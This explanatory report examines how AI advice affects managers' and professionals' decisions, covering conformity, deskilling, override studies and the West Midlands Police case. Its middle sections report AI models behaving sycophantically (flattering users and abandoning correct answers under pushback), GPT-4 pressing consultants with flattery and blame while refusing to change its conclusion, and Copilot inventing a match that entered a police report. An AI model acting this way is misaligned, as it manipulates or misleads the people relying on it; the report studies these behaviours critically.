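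Csaszar and colleagues expect companies to gain an advantage instead from private data, unusual ways of framing a problem and the ability to act quickly on forecasts. The filter company, for example, has private records of which customers reorder cartridges. These might show that its most loyal customers are landlords who buy the cheapest model, which would give the company a reason to choose low prices based on data that its rivals' chatbots don't have.

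## How human challenge weakens in groups and over time

Private data can give a company an advantage only if someone who knows about it speaks up before the decision. Suppose six managers at the water-filter company meet to choose a country. The founder brings a twelve-page paper, written by a chatbot, that recommends Poland and includes a market estimate, a budget and a list of risks. The finance director calls it thorough, and two others nod. The sales manager would prefer Turkey because of the distributor's two requests, but she keeps quiet because only twenty minutes remain. The meeting notes record that everyone agreed.

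### What an objector faces

The chatbot wrote its case for Poland in a few minutes. The sales manager would need perhaps two days to write an equally complete case for Turkey, and for now her only evidence is two phone calls. Her colleagues would be comparing a finished plan with a remark. A chatbot could write twelve pages about Turkey just as quickly, but she would have to think of asking it before the meeting.

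An objection can be useful without an alternative. If a paper recommending Poland uses an outdated tariff, its budget is wrong even if nobody has a better country in mind. But managers often answer an objection by asking what the objector would do instead. When there is already a complete recommendation, someone who has only found a fault can seem to be delaying everyone.

The sales manager would also take a personal risk. If the company follows the paper and loses money in Poland, people can blame the market or the chatbot. If it goes to Turkey at her urging and loses money, they will blame her. Suppose she gives Turkey a 65% chance of success and Poland 50%. She values the credit for a success at 1 and the blame for a failure at −3. Her expected gain from winning the argument is

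0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4

She is therefore better off staying silent, although this lowers the company's chance of success by 15 percentage points. With these stakes, she would gain from speaking up only if she were more than 75% sure that Turkey would succeed.

A group can lose most of its ability to catch errors this way. Suppose the paper contains a serious flaw, and each of the five managers who did not bring it has an independent 40% chance of noticing. If everyone who notices speaks up, the chance that the group hears an objection is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If only one in four of those who notice speaks up, each manager has a 10% chance of objecting, and the group's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

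### Two reasons for going along

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they go along to avoid friction or to be accepted. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how strong conformity can be even when the right answer is obvious. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) note in *More Isn't Always Better* that his participants conformed in 37% of trials on average when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer.

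Both kinds can occur in one meeting. The personnel manager knows little about exports, sees colleagues accepting Poland and concludes that they must have good reasons. The sales manager still prefers Turkey but does not want to embarrass the founder. A secret ballot would reveal the difference, because the personnel manager would vote for Poland and the sales manager for Turkey.

Following the majority makes sense when its members have judged the question separately. But if the finance director and the two managers who nodded have read only the chatbot's paper, the personnel manager is treating the paper and their agreement with it as four independent sources when there is only one.

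### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether several AI advisers can create pressure to conform. Their main study had 260 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant made 50 predictions of one type: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They answered before and after reading advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and each was right in 70% of cases. GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into sentences.

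Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from about 64% to 68%. Accuracy was not significantly higher with five AIs than with one on either task, and the number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending.

Agreement within the panel had a larger effect. This is how often participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it, when the panel had five AIs:

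| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

One dissenting AI significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task.

Unanimous panels were also persuasive when they were wrong. When a panel of three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on the reoffending task and 32% on the dating task. When one of the three AIs disagreed with a wrong majority, the figures were 60%, 75% and 65%.

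However, dissent made people resist correct advice too. When the majority of three AIs was right and the participant had started out wrong, one dissenting AI lowered the rate of switching from 90% to 46% on the income task, from 54% to 31% on reoffending and from 59% to 37% on dating. Dissent therefore made participants more independent, but did not clearly improve their judgment of when to follow the majority. On the reoffending task with five AIs, one dissenter even lowered accuracy from 67% to 37% in cases where participants had first disagreed with the majority.

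Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, even though it leads to over-reliance when the panel is wrong. Suppose the AIs err independently and each is right 70% of the time. Each vote in the majority's lead then multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3. A unanimous panel of three is right 93% of the time, and a unanimous panel of five 99%. But a majority of three against two is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. Agreement within the real panels was weaker evidence than this, because all the trees had learned from the same 500 cases.

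The calculation may partly explain why participants' accuracy did not improve significantly on any task after a three-to-two split. They also became less confident, with average ratings on the income task falling from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, and some participants wrote that disagreement among the AIs had confused them.

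There is little sign that people followed the AIs to avoid friction. Participants' average ratings of how pushy the AIs felt ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6. Of 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or how intelligent the AIs seemed, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In a second study, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

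Each participant decided alone, so the experiment shows how agreement among AIs affects one person, not a meeting. The sales manager is worried about the founder and her colleagues, but none of the participants had to contradict a boss.

### When the model gives way

The sales manager could put her objection to the chatbot instead of her colleagues, but many models tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that models asked for personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Users became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the agreeable AI (Stanford, 2026).

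A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or only giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two in 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They ran about 760,000 replays of short conversations in which a model had answered a question, the user added one sentence and the model answered again. In matched replays, they deleted the user's sentence so they could subtract the changes that would have happened without it.

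On 240 moral questions, a model's response depended heavily on the form of the objection. The table gives the percentage-point increase in changed verdicts for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

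Across the models, how easily an opposing opinion swayed them was almost unrelated to how easily a bare challenge did. A chatbot that keeps its answer when a user says "I'm fairly sure it's Turkey" may therefore change it when asked "Are you sure?", or the reverse. The effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions that a model answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. A choice between two plausible countries may well be such a question. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and was not swayed even on these questions.

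The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under four of the six politely worded objections, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

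Whether it pays to challenge a model depends on how often it was right to begin with. Suppose a share a of its first answers is right. After a challenge, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k), the condition given in *Room to Reconsider* (2026). If a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, challenging it helps only when its first answers are right less than 80% of the time. A model that starts at 60% gains 10 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 5. With the better model, 69% of the answers it drops were right.

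A manager who persuades the chatbot to drop its recommendation of Poland may therefore be losing good advice. Letting the model reason before it answers helps. In *Room to Reconsider*, models that could reply at length before giving a final answer corrected 6 to 31 percentage points more of their wrong answers, while the rate at which they abandoned right answers changed far less.

Agreeable advice does not always entrench people's views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, while others decided without it. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking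 to the AI than those who decided without it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that AI would push participants further apart.

Participants seem to have learned something from the conversations, because AI also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, people converged less but still did not end up significantly further apart than people without AI. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and their own model was about as sycophantic as the average. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

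Convergence can harm a group that needs objections. If the founder and the sales manager each consult a chatbot before the meeting, the founder may arrive less sure of Poland and the sales manager less sure of Turkey. This helps if the chatbot gave them both relevant information. But if it only repeated the usual case for Poland, the group may have lost its only objector.

### When the model argues back

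A model can also defend its answer. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified how the model replied when the consultants tried to check its work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes what happened as the consultants pushed harder.

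When a consultant first challenged its conclusion, GPT-4 added statistics and other information that supported it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. Some replies blamed the consultant for not supplying data.

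This is compatible with the evidence of sycophancy, because a model can agree in tone without changing its recommendation. GPT-4's replies to consultants included the line "You are correct in your assessment" alongside further arguments for its own answer. Consultants may find this harder to resist than open disagreement, because they seem to have won the argument already.

The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how much harm it did. The researcher Stephen Downes points out on the website Downes that the model dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If there was no correct answer, defending a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. The consultants also chose when to object and for how long. Their longest arguments may have been on points where GPT-4 had the most material, so we cannot prove from the logs that pushing harder caused the stronger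 persuasion.

A company also cannot assume that its current chatbot behaves like GPT-4, since Huang and Zhang found large differences even among recent models. The sales manager's chatbot may change its answer too readily when challenged, or defend it too persuasively. In both cases, the manager will learn more about whether the Polish tariff is right from the customs database than from further messages to the chatbot.

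### Better AI and less checking

A person who checks carefully in January may stop by June if the recommendations keep proving right. Checking takes the same time however reliable the AI is, but finds fewer errors as the AI improves. If each check takes half an hour and the AI is wrong once in four recommendations, someone who catches every error finds one every two hours on average. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred, the same person finds one every 50 hours.

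Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how people respond to this incentive in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, each recruiter assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and Dell'Acqua told them its accuracy in advance.

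Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI outperformed those with the 85% accurate AI. They spent more time on each application, checked the AI's claims and selected its recommended candidate less automatically. Dell'Acqua describes recruiters who followed a better AI without thinking as "falling asleep at the wheel".

Recruiters who accept every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI are right 85% of the time. To match them, recruiters using the 75%-accurate AI must correct 10 of its 25 errors per hundred recommendations without overriding any correct ones. To match the 99%-accurate AI, they would have to correct 24 of the 25. Less effort from recruiters therefore does not always make decisions worse, and Dell'Acqua does not advise companies to use worse models.

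The experiment varied how reliable the AI was, but did not follow the recruiters for months. It shows that people check less when they expect good advice, so checking would probably also decline as a company's AI improves or its staff come to trust it. The recruiters also knew the AI's accuracy, whereas managers usually have to guess it.

In a group, a more accurate AI can also damage the reputation of whoever objects to its recommendations. Suppose a manager finds something suspicious in 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones, and objects each time. Over 100 recommendations, the share of her objections that are correct depends on how accurate the AI is.

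| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong recommendations | 15 | 3 |
| Objections to right recommendations | 15 | 19 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 50% | 14% |

Her judgement is the same in both columns, but with the better AI about six in seven of her objections are wrong. Colleagues may start to ignore her, and she may decide to stop objecting. Whether that is a loss depends on how serious the errors are. If each objection takes an hour to look into, the company spends 22 hours on her 22 objections and finds three errors. That is too long if the errors are spelling mistakes, but well worth it if one of them is a failed market entry.

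### Skills that go unused

People who stop checking may also lose the ability to do it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

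Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres had AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. If this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) reflects a loss of skill, doctors would miss an adenoma in about 60 more patients per thousand whenever the AI was unavailable. All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes do not explain the drop.

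But the study was observational and had no comparable centres without AI, so the drop might have happened anyway. The doctors were also busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Chance could explain that smaller difference, but it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop would last.

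Managers may be at more or less risk of losing skill than doctors. A company has no measure of how well its managers judge foreign markets, so it may miss a decline that a clinic could notice by counting the adenomas its doctors find. But a manager who uses AI for one large decision a year would get little practice even without it.

*AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical model of how managers' judgement might change, published online by the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026. The model concerns phronesis, or practical wisdom, which includes knowing what deserves attention and applying the lessons of experience to a particular case. Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and colleagues propose that managers under time pressure use AI's answer as their first interpretation of a problem, then gather less information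 themselves and ask fewer colleagues for other views. With repetition, they become less able to form a judgement independently, which the researchers call "epistemic de-skilling".

The model also allows for the opposite, where managers who must explain a decision to colleagues, customers or a regulator have more reason to question the AI's answer and compare it with what they have seen themselves. AI can then strengthen their judgement by presenting alternatives and exposing assumptions.

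This is a theory, and nobody has yet tested it by following managers over time. The nearest evidence Nordqvist mentions is a 2025 survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions of using generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. But they were describing their own behaviour, and people may both trust AI more with an easy task and feel that the task needs less thought.

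Accountability could also backfire. If the sales manager must defend choosing Turkey but nobody has to defend choosing Poland, she has another reason to stay silent. For accountability to work as the model predicts, the founder must also explain why the company should accept the chatbot's recommendation.

### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The force sent a report to the city's safety advisory group, where the council, police and others consider the risks of public events. The visiting fans were banned. The force had based its case partly on a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place.

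The home secretary commissioned an inquiry from HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales. *Inspection of police forces contributions to safety advisory groups* draws on about 200 documents from the force, the council and others, and on interviews with people involved in planning the match, representatives of the Jewish community and Dutch police commanders. Commsrisk quotes the inspectorate's finding that the invented match, which one interviewee called "an AI hallucination", came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

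Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI. He corrected this in a letter to MPs in January 2026. According to Firstpost, he had believed that the mistake came from a Google search, and he apologised but denied any intention to mislead.

Copilot's error does not explain the rest of the force's case. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the inspectorate identified confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. The inspectorate's views were preliminary, and it said they might change as it received more information.

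The force disputes that it wanted a ban from the start. It says it was willing to admit the fans until Dutch police described the violence around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). The force said it had learned that the club's supporters were the perpetrators, not the victims, which Dutch police strongly dispute. In both accounts, the force's reasons for a ban went well beyond the invented match.

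Another mistake favoured the ban. An assistant chief constable told MPs that Jewish representatives had supported it, and Firstpost reports that the force later withdrew the claim because it had no record of such support from before the match. Nothing suggests that AI produced this claim. The force could therefore err in favour of a ban without Copilot, and would probably have recommended one even if nobody had used the tool.

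Confirmation bias can turn an AI's random errors into one-sided evidence. Suppose an assistant makes ten false statements about a club's supporters, five that favour a ban and five that count against it. Officers who expect to recommend a ban check the statements that contradict them more closely, so they catch four of those five but only one of the five that agree with them. Their report then contains four false statements in favour of a ban and one against.

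The police report may also have been harder to challenge than a chatbot's answer. If the chief constable did not know that the claim came from Copilot, members of the safety advisory group are unlikely to have known either. They received it as intelligence from the police, who were supposed to know more about the risk than anyone else in the room. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's past matches in a minute, but they would have had no reason to do so unless they doubted the police.

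## When following the AI is the better decision

Doubting the police report would have exposed the invented match, but people who doubt an AI also reject some of its good advice. If the AI is right much more often than they are, rejecting that advice can do more harm than catching the errors prevents.

### When an override helps

Suppose a manager and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90 right, the manager gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, of which the AI is right on 27 (79%) and the manager on 7. A manager who always follows the AI therefore gets 90 answers right, instead of the 70 they would get by overriding it at every disagreement.

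A manager can beat 90 only by choosing carefully when to override. If w is the share of the 7 wrong recommendations that the manager overturns, and r is the share of the 27 right ones, the number of right answers changes by

7w − 27r

Overruling the AI produces a net gain only if the manager overturns right advice less than about a quarter (7/27) as often as wrong advice.

| Manager | Wrong advice overturned | Right advice overturned | Right answers |
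|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Overrides selectively | 60% | 10% | 91.5 |
| Overrides less selectively | 60% | 30% | 86.1 |
| Always overrides | 100% | 100% | 70 |

The third manager is twice as likely to overturn wrong advice as right advice, but still loses about four right answers by reviewing the AI's work.

It helps if the manager knows things the AI doesn't, but less than one might expect. Even if the manager's 70 right answers included all ten questions the AI got wrong, the AI would be right in 30 of their 40 disagreements. Review also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, then for review to help, the manager would have to overturn right advice less than about a fortieth as often as wrong advice.

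The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. If accepting wrong advice costs the company ten times as much as rejecting right advice, the third manager's overrides are well worth making, even though most are mistaken.

Raees and Papangelis do not consider reliance appropriate when someone follows an accurate AI on everything, because that person is not telling right advice from wrong. By that standard, the manager who always follows the AI does badly, accepting all ten of its errors. But that manager still gets more answers right than the third manager, so a company that only tries to reduce over-reliance could make its decisions worse.

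### How accurate the AI has to be

Shaw and Nave's first study allows an estimate of how accurate an AI must be for access to it to help. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% with access to an AI that was right and 31.5% with access to one that was wrong. If the AI is right a share q of the time, people with access should solve

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

percent of the puzzles. This is more than 45.8% if q is above (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 0.36. With an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, it comes to 51.3%.

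With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 67%, but someone who copied every answer would get 90%. Most of the difference is because participants consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles. Copying every answer would beat what participants actually did if the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice in many areas.

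The break-even point assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the AI is, but the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* checked less when they had a better AI. People with a better AI may catch fewer of its errors but also accept more of its good advice. If people with a 90%-accurate AI solved 90% of the puzzles it got right and 10% of those it got wrong, they would solve 82% overall, above the 67% that the formula predicts.

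The 36% figure also depends on the puzzles, because many people would have made the planted mistakes without the AI. On tasks where people working alone would seldom make the AI's mistakes, the AI would have to be right more than 36% of the time to be worth consulting.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

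The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Two tasks from one of the experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate, illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
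| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well, and the company has the least need for AI on those tasks.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the gap was closing. But the same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the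 AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to g = −0.20.

Generative AI has therefore not removed the gap, but peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably used models that are now out of date. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because it uses whichever of the two scored higher in the experiment, while a company has to predict which will do better.

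People may also do better once they learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the answers, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and answers, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

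### Good advice that people reject

Before chatbots became common, researchers worried that people trusted algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion" in 2015, and business writers soon advised managers on how to overcome it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued instead that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also describe how companies that sell algorithmic advice often make it look human. The clothing company Stitch Fix, for example, uses algorithms to help choose clothes but encloses a personal note from a stylist.

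People sometimes rely too much on algorithms and sometimes avoid them, and the task may influence which tendency prevails. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that research on automation bias has mostly covered tasks with an answer people could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault, while studies of aversion have mostly covered forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Even the best forecaster is often wrong, so people soon see the algorithm fail. Someone who then abandons an algorithm that is wrong three times in ten may rely instead on their own judgement, which is wrong four times in ten.

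Doctors may also undervalue an AI's warnings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes the Swedish-led ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists and an AI examined the mammograms of 54,991 women. Radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall for further tests.

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
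| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

These figures imply that about five cancers were found per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist and ten per 1,000 flagged by the AI, even though the radiologists recalled only a third as many women from the AI's group. This suggests that they should have recalled more of the women the AI flagged, though they may have already picked out the most suspicious cases, leaving few cancers among the rest. The researchers planned to look for missed cancers after a longer follow-up.

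Disagreement also takes up experts' time. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* describes a study at two centres that compared pairs of human readers with pairs of one human and one AI. When a pair included an AI, a third reader had to settle disagreements 142% more often at one centre and 22% more often at the other. The total workload still fell, and the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

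### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions provide some of the best records of what happens when professionals override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

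Comparing judges fairly with the algorithm is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar ones jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse.

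The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, even though they overrode it about as often and for defendants who seemed similar.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Most of these judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, but requiring all of them to follow it would have lost the skill of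 the best judges.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a different result from the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which included 1,891 cases. The score had no significant effect on how often decisions were wrong. Following the algorithm alone would have led to more errors than the human decisions did, because it was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out that the trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. But it does show that a recommendation does not deserve deference merely because an algorithm produced it.

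Overrides can also make outcomes more or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened racial disparities. In Virginia, a risk tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, but judges prevented much of this by departing from its recommendations.

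### Child-protection workers who override one

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused some of the displayed scores to be wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to find out whether the workers noticed.

Workers often spotted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. There, they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation,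 compared with 66% of all the reports it had marked, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could see the original records, which were still correct, and had learned to do the job without a score. The overrides prevented harm from a software fault, but this does not show that workers would make better decisions than the tool when it works properly.

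Grimon and Mills come closer to answering that question. In their trial of 4,681 children in another US county, teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

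The workers seem to have achieved this because the score helped them use other information. They did not do it by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes referred more often to who had custody of a child and what had changed in the family. The algorithm had data on past contact with the authorities but not on what the latest caller had reported.

It also predicted how likely a child was to end up in foster care, while the workers needed to know how much a visit would help. Suppose a visit would reduce one child's risk of serious harm from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 10%. An algorithm that ranks children by risk would send the investigator to the first child, but a visit to the second would do four times as much good.

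The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Workers with the tool did better than this estimate, even though its assumptions favoured the algorithm, but chance could explain the difference. The trial is good evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that they improved decisions by departing from it.

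### Where the case for following the AI is weakest

An AI's average accuracy can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. A manager who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow it on ordinary cases and override it on unusual ones, which would raise overall accuracy to 92.5%.

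But the manager has to recognise which cases are unusual. There are nine times as many ordinary cases, so this policy helps only if the share of ordinary cases the manager mistakes for unusual ones is less than a ninth of the share of unusual cases they spot. People may not do better on unusual cases anyway. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone on cases unlike those it had learned from.

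Following the AI is also harder to defend when it has not been given the decision-maker's goals. US bail judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so comparing them with a risk score is reasonably fair. *Man and machine* notes that sentencing also involves punishment and deterrence, so a sentencing judge who departs from a risk score may have predicted the risk correctly but given more weight to those aims. Likewise, owners who reject the most profitable market may have judged its profits correctly but mostly want to avoid a loss.

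People on the spot may know something the AI does not, as the sales manager does about the distributor in Turkey. Such knowledge does not always help. In the bail study, most of the judges had extra information and still did worse than the algorithm. The sales manager could also tell the chatbot about the distributor. If it still recommends Poland, her information is no longer a reason to think she knows better, unless she has grounds to believe the chatbot has misjudged its importance.

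Even when each company is right to follow the AI, a lender or a government may want some of them to decide independently, so that they do not all fail together.

The hardest part of a decision such as which country to enter is knowing how accurate the AI is. The bail study drew on years of cases, but the founder has no record of how often the chatbot's advice on foreign markets, or the managers' own choices, have been right. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the managers 70%, they should seldom override it. If the chatbot is right only 75% of the time and the managers still 70%, it is right in just 56% of their disagreements. The managers can then improve on its advice if, when they disagree with it, they overturn right recommendations at less than about 78% of the rate at which they overturn wrong ones.

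## Measures that preserve alternatives and challenge

The founder has no record of how often the chatbot is right about foreign markets, but the company can still decide what its managers do before they see a recommendation, what form the recommendation takes and what must happen before anyone acts on it. If fewer people accept the AI's answer, that does not by itself show that such a measure works, because they may be rejecting good advice as well as bad.

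### Writing down options first

The simplest measure is for each manager to write down what the problem is and which countries to consider before anyone opens the chatbot. In the earlier example, the company's chance of considering the best country was 83% with the five managers' own lists and 50% with the chatbot's list. Adding the chatbot's list to the managers' lists raises the chance to 1 − (0.7⁵ × 0.5), or 92%, if the chatbot's omissions are independent of theirs.

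*Timing Matters* (2025) compared two groups, 60 people in all, who came up with supporting ideas for a piece of writing. Those who thought alone before using a language model produced 5.6 ideas on average, and those who used it from the start produced 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group's ideas were less similar to the model's (an average similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90) but not significantly more varied. Thinking alone first therefore seems to protect people's own ideas, though it may not widen their range.

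The loss of strategic focus in the INSEAD trial suggests that managers should also define the problem themselves before using a language model.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's does not always make the final answer more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases, some with a version of GPT customised for collaboration. Compared with clinicians who used conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher, and those who saw it after giving their own scored 6.8 points higher. Chance could explain the difference between these two groups.

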